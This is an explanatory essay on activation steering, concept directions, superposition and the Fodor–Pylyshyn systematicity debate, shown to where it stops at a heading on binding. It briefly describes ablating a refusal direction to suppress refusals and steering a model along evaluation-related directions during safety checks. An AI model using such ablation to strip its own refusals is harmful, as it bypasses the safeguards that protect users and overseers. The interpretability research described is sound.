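# Compositional representation in neural networks and whether steering along concept directions generalizes

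## What does it mean to steer a model along a concept, and for its concepts to combine?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it or rewording the request. A language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute which word is likely to come next. To steer it, a researcher adds another list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's own at some point in that computation. If the vector corresponds to politeness, the replies usually become more polite.

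Steering builds on the observation that many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of a network's internal numbers, and that moving along a direction strengthens or weakens its concept. If that holds widely, directions could serve as reusable parts. A developer could combine politeness with brevity, or apply either one to any kind of text or to only one speaker in a dialogue. Whether neural networks have such reusable parts is an older question, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made famous in 1988.

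The answer matters to safety researchers because steering offers control over a model without retraining it. Researchers have tried to steer refusal, bias and hallucination (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026, *SteeringSafety*), as well as honesty. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering usually needs less data than further training and takes little compute to apply. Developers already use it in safety work. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic's researchers steered it along directions related to evaluations as part of their checks (Hua, *Tim Hua's Shortform*). A developer who relied on steering in a finished product would probably want to steer several behaviours at once, in conversations that nobody had foreseen. But Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls the current technique "often brittle",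 and Siu and colleagues found that steering one safety behaviour often shifts others.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Braun's example, the word "cat" becomes token number 1777, whose vector begins with 0.41. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other token positions, and a second step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

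An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steers four models with 28 or 32 layers, whose activations each contain 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as "lists of raw numbers" that are opaque to human readers.

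Layers in a transformer, the standard design for language models, do not overwrite the vector they receive. Each one computes an update and adds it. After layer ℓ the activation is therefore the token's starting vector plus every update so far:

h_ℓ = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ

This running sum is the *residual stream*. In its course notes, the Bau Lab traces the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

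The network also adds vectors to the residual stream in its normal operation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out that each neuron in a layer's second step adds one fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". How much a neuron adds depends on the text, whereas a researcher steering a model usually adds the same vector whatever the text is about.

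### Finding a concept direction

The commonest recipe is *difference in means*. The researcher collects prompts that show the concept and prompts that lack it, records the activation for each at one layer, averages the two groups and subtracts:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Suppose a toy model has activations of two numbers, and the concept is politeness. Two polite prompts produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two blunt prompts produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The polite average is (5, 6) and the blunt average is (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction but has length 1.

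The dot product of an activation with v measures how much politeness the activation contains. For the blunt prompt at (1, 3), it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. The other blunt prompt scores 2.6, and the polite ones score 6.4 and 9.2, so any cut-off between 3.0 and 6.4 sorts all four correctly. A classifier of this form is a linear *probe*. In practice, researchers often train a probe's weights on labelled examples instead of taking them from the averages.

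Subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common and keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. If the polite prompts are also longer, v will mix politeness with length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this contamination as a risk even when the network encodes the target concept linearly. Contrastive Activation Addition, the version of the method that Raj used, reduces the problem by pairing two opposed answers to the same question, so that the question cancels out.

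### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation h:

h' = h + αv

The strength α sets how far the activation moves. A positive α pushes it towards the concept, a negative α pushes it away, and zero changes nothing. In the toy model, α = 5 moves the blunt prompt from (1, 3) to (4, 7) and raises its politeness reading from 3.0 to 8.0, well inside the polite range. The researcher must also choose a layer and the token positions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a fairly typical set-up, with a unit-length v applied at layer 40 and at every token position during generation. The model always picked its most probable token, so any difference from the run with α = 0 came from the steering.

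Activations differ in size between layers and between models, so the same α can make a relatively small change at one layer and a large one at another. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how a model's behaviour changes with steering strength. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as narcissism, gave it a series of statements, and asked whether each was something it would say. The probability of an answer that fits the persona rose almost linearly for strengths between −1 and 1 on their scale, and levelled off outside that range. We would expect this S-shape if each unit of strength adds a constant amount to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Adding 1 to the log-odds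 raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

Stronger steering also degrades the model more. Raj chose strengths that kept estimated drops on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, still rose by 6.6% on average. The damage closely tracked the relative size of the added vector.

*Ablation* removes the concept direction instead of pushing along it. With a unit vector v, the formula is:

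h' = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v is the reading from before, and multiplying v by it gives the part of h that lies along v. For the blunt prompt, the result is (1, 3) − 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6), which has a politeness reading of zero. This formula needs no α because the activation determines how much of v is subtracted. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both formulas to the same behaviour, adding a refusal direction to induce refusals and projecting it out to suppress them.

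Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that addition depends on the length and sign of v, while ablation depends only on the line v lies on, so v and −v have the same effect. Ablation sets the reading to zero, which does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent. In the toy model, the blunt prompts have an average reading of 2.8, so ablation pushes even them to a value that no prompt produced. ACE, one of the methods that Siu and colleagues compare, avoids this by shifting activations towards the average reading of the negative examples.

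### Directions that overlap

*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular, or orthogonal) to −1 (opposite). If brevity has the direction (1, 0) in the toy model, its cosine similarity with politeness is 0.6, so adding 5v to steer toward politeness also raises the brevity reading by 5 × 0.6 = 3. If the two directions were perpendicular, the brevity reading would not change. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes perpendicular concept directions as the ideal setting, in which steering one concept does not interfere with another.

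Real networks cannot reach this ideal for all their concepts if they have more concepts than dimensions, because at least one pair of directions must then overlap (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues called the encoding of more concepts than dimensions *superposition*. In the small networks they trained, the directions formed pairs, triangles and pentagons.

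Levine works through an example in which five concept directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. When two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72° is 0.31. Concepts that are not neighbours are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81, so the reading falls to 0.19. Such errors are tolerable while few concepts are active at once, and a space of thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane, because their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Steering along one concept shifts the reading for another by α times the cosine of the angle between them, so an overlap that is harmless in normal operation may matter once α is large.

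Superposition also makes the directions hard to find without knowing in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a large set of directions d_1, d_2, … and rewrites each activation as

h ≈ b + x_1d_1 + x_2d_2 + …

where b is a constant and nearly all the x's are zero. Its training penalizes both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable directions from a one-layer transformer. Later work found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up made the model write about the bridge, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount. Levine raises a doubt that such demonstrations do not settle in general: the learned directions may be ones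 that the network uses, or merely a coordinate system that makes its activations easy to describe.

### Reading, storing and changing

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks encode high-level concepts as directions whose contributions add up. It has roots in work on word vectors, where king − man + woman is close to queen. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, and found that those papers disagree on what it means. Bigelow and colleagues distinguish three ideas within it: a probe can read the concept, the activation stores concepts as a sum, and pushing the activation along the concept's direction changes behaviour.

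There is plenty of evidence that concepts can be read from a network's activations, though the results depend heavily on picking the right concept. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white stones were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. A high score shows that the information is present, but an experimenter has to intervene to show that the network uses it to produce an answer. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) adds that a classifier can separate the values of a concept even where no consistent direction leads from one value to another.

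Additive storage is a stronger claim. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), splits it into two properties. Composition as addition means that the network represents several concepts together as the sum of their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that more of a concept gives a longer vector in the same direction. Neither property requires a concept to be one-dimensional. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, but the vectors on that circle could still add to those of other concepts. Researchers disagree about how widely additive storage holds. Braun thinks it is almost certainly false that networks encode all concepts as well-behaved directions. The weaker claim, that they encode some concepts this way, is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues want researchers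 to specify the model, layer, concept and data each time they make such a claim.

The best-known success in steering behaviour is refusal. Levine describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction in several chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse and can also be used to turn refusal on or off. A direction that predicts a behaviour does not always change it, however, and Bigelow and colleagues saw no clear effect of steering in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. Even when steering succeeds, it is weak evidence about how a network stores a concept. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that steering needs only places in the network where an added vector has predictable effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. If scaling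 a vector changed only the intensity of a concept, increasing its strength would produce more of the same behaviour, not a different task.

The vector used to read a concept and the vector used to change it are different kinds of object. In Levine's example, a model has processed "The keys on the table". A probe for grammatical number is a set of weights that predicts from the activation whether the subject is plural, while a steering vector is added to the activation to make "are" more likely relative to "is". Yao and colleagues show that the two respond differently to a change of scale. If we multiply the first coordinate of the toy model by ten, the difference vector (3, 4) becomes (30, 4), but the probe weights (0.6, 0.8) must become (0.06, 0.8) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between the two vectors drops from 1 to about 0.21, although the activations contain the same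 information.

### Testing whether directions work as parts

If concept directions are reusable parts, adding two of them should combine their effects. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for an email to the landlord about a broken heater, and the developer has one vector, v, for brevity and another, w, for friendliness. Steering with h' = h + αv + βw should make the email as short as v alone would and as friendly as w alone would. The addition in the formula is exact, but later layers don't necessarily preserve it. Many transformers rescale an activation to a standard length before each step. If an activation has 6 units along v and nothing else, adding 8 units along a perpendicular w makes its length 10, so after rescaling, the component along v is only 0.6 of the standard length instead of all of it. Whether the effects count as adding also depends on the scale used to measure them. If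 effects add in log-odds, two vectors that each raise a probability from 50% to 73% will together raise it to 88%, which is less than the 96% expected from adding percentage points.

A part should also *keep its effect in a new context*. Suppose a researcher computes an honesty vector from true and false statements about geography, then uses it to steer a model's feedback on a draft wedding speech. If the vector captured honesty in general, the feedback should become franker. If it captured something about factual statements, it may have no effect. Braun uses "universality" to mean that a direction stays the same across contexts and even languages. Testing for it requires prompts of a different kind from those used to compute the vector, because held-out items from the same dataset share its format and incidental patterns.

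Finally, steering should affect *the right entity*. Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story in which a calm grandmother comforts a frightened child, and the developer adds a vector for calmness. The grandmother should become calmer and the child should stay frightened, but nothing in αv specifies the grandmother. A sum of vectors for "grandmother", "child", "calm" and "frightened" is the same whichever of them is frightened, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) treats how networks represent such relationships as an open problem. Similarly, a developer wants a model to refuse only harmful requests, but Siu and colleagues note that adding the refusal vector makes models refuse every prompt.

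## Did Fodor and Pylyshyn show that neural networks cannot represent compositionally?

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not show this or claim to. In the 1980s many psychologists began to model the mind with neural networks, an approach called *connectionism*. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) objected that such networks could not explain why people who can think one thought can always think certain others. They accepted that a network could run a system of symbols, as a computer's circuits run a program, and could then represent as compositionally as any computer. But they argued that in that case the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware running them.

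A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) traces how this principle began as a tool for designing logical languages and, after Noam Chomsky's work on grammar, became a hypothesis about how people understand sentences they have never heard. The dispute that began in 1988 is largely about whether a vector can have the kind of parts this hypothesis requires.

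### Two machines that infer "A" from "A and B"

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that can both infer "A" from "A and B". The classical machine, which works like an ordinary computer, writes expressions on a tape. Its one rule is to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. The connectionist machine has a node for "A and B", a node for "A", and a link that lets activity spread from the first to the second.

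On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A". The rule responds to the form "P and Q", so it works just as well when P and Q are themselves long expressions. In the network, the node for "A and B" contains no node for "A". Its label looks complex, but the label is there for human readers, and erasing it would not change how the machine runs.

A classical *constituent* is a part that is physically present whenever the whole is. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the parts of a mental symbol correspond to physical structures in the brain, and that these structures cause behaviour. A classical system must also use the structure of its expressions when it computes.

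### The argument from systematicity

An older argument for constituents began from *productivity*. People can understand indefinitely many sentences, and a finite brain can apparently manage this only by building long representations out of shorter ones. Connectionists could reject the premise, since nobody has ever understood more than a finite number of sentences. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed the difficulty on limited memory, and noted that people have no trouble with "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". Still, they preferred an argument that did not depend on infinite abilities. It runs as follows:

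1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This regularity is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. A connectionist network has no such parts unless it implements a symbol system.
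5. Connectionism therefore either leaves systematicity unexplained or describes only the machinery on which a symbol system runs.

Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in that position, and this systematicity needs explaining. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that inference is systematic too. Nobody can infer that John went to the store from a sentence saying that he went with one other person or with three, but not from a sentence saying that he went with two. They extended the claim to animals on thinner evidence, writing that they were "prepared to bet" that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

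Russin and colleagues take a test of compositionality from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Suppose a language has 10 names and 10 predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them, while another has memorized the meaning of each sentence separately. Both understand all 100 sentences, but if we teach each of them one sentence with a new name, only the first speaker should understand that name with the other nine predicates. Machine-learning researchers now test networks in much the same way, by leaving some combinations of familiar words out of the training data.

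Some critics denied that thought is systematic, and McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, was still defending the claim that it is two decades later. Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of systematicity is harder to assess. A connectionist could build a network that has a node for every rearrangement of every thought it can represent. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this would describe the regularity without explaining what produces it, and that symbol systems were the only known mechanism that could produce it. Yet symbols do not guarantee systematicity by themselves, because a programmer could write a classical program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". The classical theory does offer a natural way to get systematicity, since the simplest rule that covers one sentence also covers the other.

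### Why a list of features is not enough

Many connectionists spread each concept over many units instead of using one node per concept, so that *cup* might include a unit for having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that such units are constituents. Having a handle is part of the definition of a cup, but it is not part of the representation of *cup* the way the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary".

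They also considered a network that represents a thought as a set of active features, such as *John-agent*, *loves* and *Mary-patient* (the agent acts and the patient is acted on). This works for one thought at a time. But to represent that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the network activates six features, and the same six would be active if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary. The features don't specify which verb Mary is the patient of. A designer could add more specific features, such as *agent-of-loving-Mary*, but the network would then need roughly as many features as the language has sentences. *John-agent* and *John-patient* would also be as unrelated as any other two features, which would leave unexplained why a mind that has one also has the other.

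Fodor and Pylyshyn saw four options for connectionists: insist on unstructured representations, accept structured ones but keep purely associative processes, treat networks as implementations of symbol systems, or limit networks to tasks such as statistical inference. They had no objection to treating networks as implementations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* calls researchers who take this route *implementational* connectionists and those who want to do without symbols *radical* connectionists.

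The dilemma is serious for psychologists who hoped that networks would replace symbols, but it matters much less to someone who wants to steer a language model. If the model turned out to implement a symbol system, a developer would have good reason to expect reusable parts inside it, but would still have to find out how the network encodes them.

### Compositional without containing the parts

Philosophers and modellers soon disputed the step from "no literal parts" to "no compositional structure". Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguished two ways to build a complex representation. In *concatenative* compositionality, the whole contains a token of each part, as "P and Q" contains "P". In *functional* compositionality, the whole need not contain such tokens, but general and reliable processes must exist to build the whole from its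 parts and recover the parts from the whole.

His example is a numbering scheme that the logician Kurt Gödel devised. Give the symbol "not" the code 3 and the sentence P the code 5. To encode "not P", use the first code as an exponent of 2 and the second as an exponent of 3:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

Every whole number has only one prime factorization, so anyone can factor 1944 and recover 3 and 5 in the right order. The reverse order would give 2⁵ × 3³ = 864. The scheme therefore encodes both the parts and their arrangement, even though neither 3 nor 5 is a digit of 1944.

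According to van Gelder, classical theories require concatenation, but connectionist models increasingly did not use it. He thought Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked a class of representations that could reflect a sentence's structure in their own internal structure without containing its words. He conceded that connectionists had "scarcely begun" to build processes that exploit such structure, and he claimed only that there was no obstacle in principle.

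Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, disputes that the distinction matters. He argues that the hypothesis that we think in symbols does not require the symbols to sit side by side, so a network with functional compositionality would be a new kind of symbol system. Van Gelder had anticipated this reply and thought it conceded too much, because classical theorists explain behaviour by the causal powers of symbols that are physically present. If Aydede is right, the classical theory survives but no longer rules out much that a connectionist would want to build.

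The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to represent constituents in vectors. His *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* uses the tensor product to combine a vector for a role, such as the agent, with a vector for its filler, such as John. The network represents a whole structure as the sum of these role-filler vectors. John as agent and John as patient then have different vectors, but both come from the same vector for John, a relation that a list of features leaves out.

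Smolensky also doubted that a constituent must have the same representation in every context. He suggested finding the representation of coffee by comparing "can with coffee" and "can without coffee", which is a one-example version of the difference-in-means recipe for steering vectors. He expected a different result from starting with a tree or a man instead of a can. He thought the various coffee vectors would share a family resemblance and would not need to have more in common than that.

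Fodor and Pylyshyn did not think it was enough for a word to have similar meanings in different contexts. In their example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" means the same thing in both premises. If its two meanings were only similar, someone would have to explain what kind of similarity guarantees the conclusion. It would not be enough for both relations to be transitive, because "furrier than" is also transitive, and we cannot conclude anything about speed from rabbits being furrier than Ferraris. This objection is strong against a theory of exact logical reasoning, but it has less force against a system that is only approximately reliable, because vectors that differ slightly between contexts may still produce the right answer nearly every time.

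### Chalmers's network

The philosopher David Chalmers's *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990) offers a logical objection and an experiment. The objection is that the 1988 argument proves too much. It starts with networks that have one node per concept and extends the conclusion to all distributed representations. But a network that runs a symbol system also uses distributed representations, and everyone agrees that it can be compositional, so the extension must fail somewhere. Fodor and Pylyshyn had pointed out that a distributed pattern can lack constituents, but their argument needed the stronger claim that it must lack them.

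This exposes a gap in the argument, but it does not give an example of a network that the argument overlooks. To provide one, Chalmers trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones without taking them apart. He started with a design by Jordan Pollack, in which a network learns to compress three vectors into one and then reconstruct them. Each word was a list of 13 numbers, so the network compressed 39 numbers into 13. It could also take a compressed vector as one of its three inputs, which let it encode phrases inside sentences. With five possible words in each of three positions, there were 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passive counterparts. The network learned to encode and decode all 250.

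Chalmers then trained a second network on 75 of the pairs. Its input was the 13-number code for an active sentence, and its target was the code for the passive version. When he gave it the other 50 active sentences, all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. A network trained in the opposite direction also made no mistakes. Neither network extracted "John" or "Michael" from the code before transforming it, which a classical program would have to do.

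The perfect score came from a narrow test. The encoder had already seen all 250 sentences, so the 50 test sentences were new only to the network that transformed them, and they contained no new words. Handling new words is a common difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Gary Marcus's complaint that Jeffrey Elman's network, another well-known one from the period, could not extend its grammar to new vocabulary, and Steven Phillips's answer that classical systems do no better. Chalmers's result still refutes the claim that a network must unpack a sentence before it can respond to its structure. But it does not explain why minds are always systematic, since he could presumably have trained the same network to transform half of the sentences correctly and scramble the rest.

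Classical theorists were not persuaded. Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that they knew of no major supporter of the classical view who had conceded in print that a network had met the challenge.

### Can a constituent that is not present cause anything?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), a rejoinder to Smolensky, Fodor and McLaughlin argued that his constituents have no causal role. When a classical machine writes "John loves Mary", it also writes "John", and later steps can act on that token. A network that produces a sum of vectors contains only the sum, not the vectors a theorist adds to obtain it. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that these absent vectors cannot cause anything, so the structure of the sum cannot explain why the network behaves systematically.

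In the toy model of politeness, the average polite activation was (5, 6), which is the blunt average (2, 2) plus the steering vector (3, 4). But it is also the sum of (1, 5) and (4, 1), and of infinitely many other pairs. The network holds only the 5 and the 6, which give us no reason to prefer one split over another. If we say that the politeness part, (3, 4), made the reply polite, Fodor and McLaughlin can answer that we chose the split and that the 5 and the 6 caused the polite reply.

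This objection looks weaker once we consider the rest of the network. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. For (5, 6) the result is 7.8. Moving the activation any distance along (−0.8, 0.6) leaves the result unchanged, because that direction is perpendicular to the unit's weights. Only movement along (0.6, 0.8) changes it. The weights of later layers therefore determine which components of an activation affect later computation, whatever decomposition the theorist prefers. They do not determine a single complete set of parts, though, because different units can respond to different components of the same vector.

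An intervention experiment can test whether a proposed constituent affects the model's behavior. Suppose a model reads "John thanked Mary" and a researcher has vectors for John as agent and Bill as agent. The researcher subtracts the John vector, adds the Bill vector, changes nothing else, and asks the model who thanked whom. If the constituents are real, the model should answer that Bill thanked Mary. The swap should also work with other verbs and patients, including ones not used to compute the vectors, and random vectors of the same length should not have this effect. A probe cannot provide this evidence because it only reads the activation.

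If such an experiment succeeds, the component is a cause in one standard philosophical sense, because changing it and nothing else changes the outcome. It also has the specific effect that its supposed meaning predicts, in many sentences. These properties are most of what a psychologist or a safety researcher would want from a constituent.

Fodor and McLaughlin could accept every such result and still object, because they require a part to be physically present in the whole. A swap changes the numbers in the network's units, and they could say that those numbers caused the new answer. More experiments of this kind would not settle the disagreement about what counts as a part. Even if the swaps worked for every sentence, that would not show that the network is non-classical, because a classical theorist could take it as proof that the network implements symbols. An experiment on a trained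 network also shows only that this particular network is systematic, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why there are no unsystematic minds.

In practice, the intervention may also put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Researchers can reduce this risk by using vectors and strengths taken from the network's normal activity, but the altered combination may still be unnatural. In that case, the experiment shows what the network can respond to, but perhaps not how it ordinarily represents who thanked whom.

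In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) again argued that Smolensky's proposal, that vectors encode classical tree structures, did not work.

### Lake and Baroni's trained systematicity

By the 2020s, networks were writing grammatical prose and computer programs, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that they could not handle structure. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni took up the 1988 challenge by asking whether *meta-learning* could make an ordinary transformer systematic. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one from a few examples.

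Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) describe the set-up in detail in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. In each task, or *episode*, the network must translate a miniature language of eight made-up words into sequences made from six colours. Some words stand for a colour, and others are instructions, such as to repeat what came before or to swap the phrases on either side. The network sees a set of translated examples and must then translate new sequences by the same hidden rules.

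The meanings change between episodes, so memorizing them doesn't help. "Fep" might mean "do it twice" in one episode and "red" in another. The network has to infer each word's meaning from the examples and then combine it with the other words. Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 episodes, then tested it on episodes with new combinations of three instruction rules. They concluded that it matched or exceeded people at systematic generalization.

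This bears on the 1988 argument because a training procedure could explain what makes a network systematic. Woydt and colleagues agree that a learning method that reliably produced compositional networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn. A single such network would not, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that one could exist.

They do not think that Lake and Baroni found one, partly because of how the network was tested. The colour assigned to each word and the name given to each instruction are arbitrary. When Woydt and colleagues ignored those labels, they found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of instruction rules that had already occurred in training. In those episodes, the network could have recognized a familiar pattern and worked out only which new word played which part. That is still a form of generalization, and it resembles what people do when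 they meet a new verb in a familiar kind of sentence. But it is easier than combining rules that have never occurred together, which only 21 episodes required.

Woydt and colleagues also ran the published network ten times on every test question. In the three worst episodes, it answered correctly 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst one, "fep" meant "twice" and "gazzer" meant "thrice". "Gazzer" appeared in several examples, but "fep" appeared in only one, which also contained "gazzer". The network often treated "fep" as if it meant "thrice" too. In another episode, it grouped words differently in sequences that had the same pattern and differed only in their colour words.

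The inconsistent grouping is a more telling failure than the low scores. A rule that responds to structure should produce the same grouping whichever colour word fills a slot, just as the classical machine works the same way whatever P and Q are. The low scores come from the worst 3 of 200 episodes, and people also make mistakes on such tasks. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed people's trouble with nested sentences on limited memory, so a connectionist can fairly make the same allowance for networks. But limited memory does not obviously explain why changing a colour would change the grouping. The errors also come from a transformer trained only on this artificial task, so they cannot establish the general claim in the paper's subtitle that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality.

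Russin and colleagues are more optimistic about networks in general. They review two ways to encourage compositional generalization: building a helpful bias into the architecture, and meta-learning. They also present evidence that predicting the next word in a large body of text works as a kind of meta-learning. This is plausible because a document often introduces a name or technical term and then uses it in new sentences, and a model predicts better if it picks up the meaning from the first few uses. If so, large language models may have had something like Lake and Baroni's training without anyone designing the episodes.

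None of these results shows how the networks represent anything. Lake and Baroni tested behaviour, and a network can translate "fep" correctly without one reusable vector for it. Woydt and colleagues make the same point when they call for models whose representations researchers can inspect.

Queloz argues in *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) that the debate has also conflated different demands. He distinguishes four senses of "the systematicity of thought" and holds that doing so largely removes the conflict Fodor and Pylyshyn saw between systematicity and connectionism. In his view, connectionist models still have not met a "hard" challenge, which is to make a whole body of thought consistent, coherent and organized by principles. A model could recombine "John", "Mary" and "loves" perfectly and still contradict itself from one conversation to the next. Recombination is the more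 immediate issue for steering, but a developer who wants an honest model presumably also wants consistent answers.

### What each side predicts for a concept direction

Suppose a researcher computes a direction for suspicion from stories in which a detective suspects a butler. The researcher then adds it while a model continues a story about a teacher and a pupil, to try to make the teacher suspect the pupil.

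In the classical view, "suspicious" makes about the same contribution to every thought that contains it. If the model implements symbols and the vector captures the symbol for suspicion, the vector should work for the teacher as well as the detective. It should also work when the pupil suspects the teacher, provided the researcher can specify who should be suspicious. If the model has only learned associations, Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect arbitrary gaps. The vector might work for detectives and police officers, who are often suspicious in fiction, but fail for teachers or for one particular verb.

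Smolensky's view suggests something in between. Suspicion would have a somewhat different vector in each context, as coffee does, so the effect should weaken gradually as the new story becomes less like the original ones. The effect should also depend on roles. A vector for the detective as the one who suspects should still work when he suspects someone new, but it may not when he becomes the suspect. A researcher could check both predictions by computing the vector separately in several contexts, then comparing the vectors' cosine similarities and their effects on the model's stories.

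We can't predict anything from functional compositionality until we know how the network encodes the parts. In Gödel's numbering, for example, if Q has the code 7, then "not Q" is 2³ × 3⁷ = 17,496, and we get from "not P" to "not Q" by adding 15,552. If "possibly" has the code 4, then "possibly P" is 3,888, and adding 15,552 gives 19,440. But "possibly Q" is 34,992, and 19,440 decodes to a string of three symbols instead of two. The scheme is perfectly systematic, but adding a difference computed in one context gives the wrong result in another because the scheme combines parts by multiplying. Multiplying by 9 turns P into Q in both cases. Similarly, if the suspicion vector fails on the teacher, that is evidence that the model does not store suspicion as the same added vector in both stories, but much weaker evidence that it has no reusable representation of suspicion.

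## How can one vector say who did what to whom?

A plain sum of concept vectors loses track of who is who, as in the story of the calm grandmother and the frightened child. If a model stored a conversation between an angry user and a calm assistant in this way, it would compute

user + angry + assistant + calm

With user = (0.6, 0.8), assistant = (0.8, −0.6), angry = (1, 2) and calm = (2, −1), adding all four vectors gives (4.4, 1.2). The sum is the same whether the user is angry and the assistant calm or the other way round, so no later layer could determine from it who is angry.

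Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that it also arises in arithmetic, where simply adding the vectors for each symbol would give 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 the same vector. Language models can tell these apart, so their activations must contain more than this sum.

Giving each combination, such as "angry user", its own vector would avoid the problem, but the model would need a lot of vectors, which is also Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to very specific features. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses sentences in which any of 77 occupations can be the subject or the object and any of five verbs can link them. Representing these sentences would take 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 vectors if each combination of a word and a position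 had its own, but only 82 + 3 = 85 if words and positions had separate vectors. The gap widens as the vocabulary grows. Unrelated vectors would also be a poor basis for steering, because finding the one for an angry user would not help find the one for an angry assistant.

### Binding by multiplication

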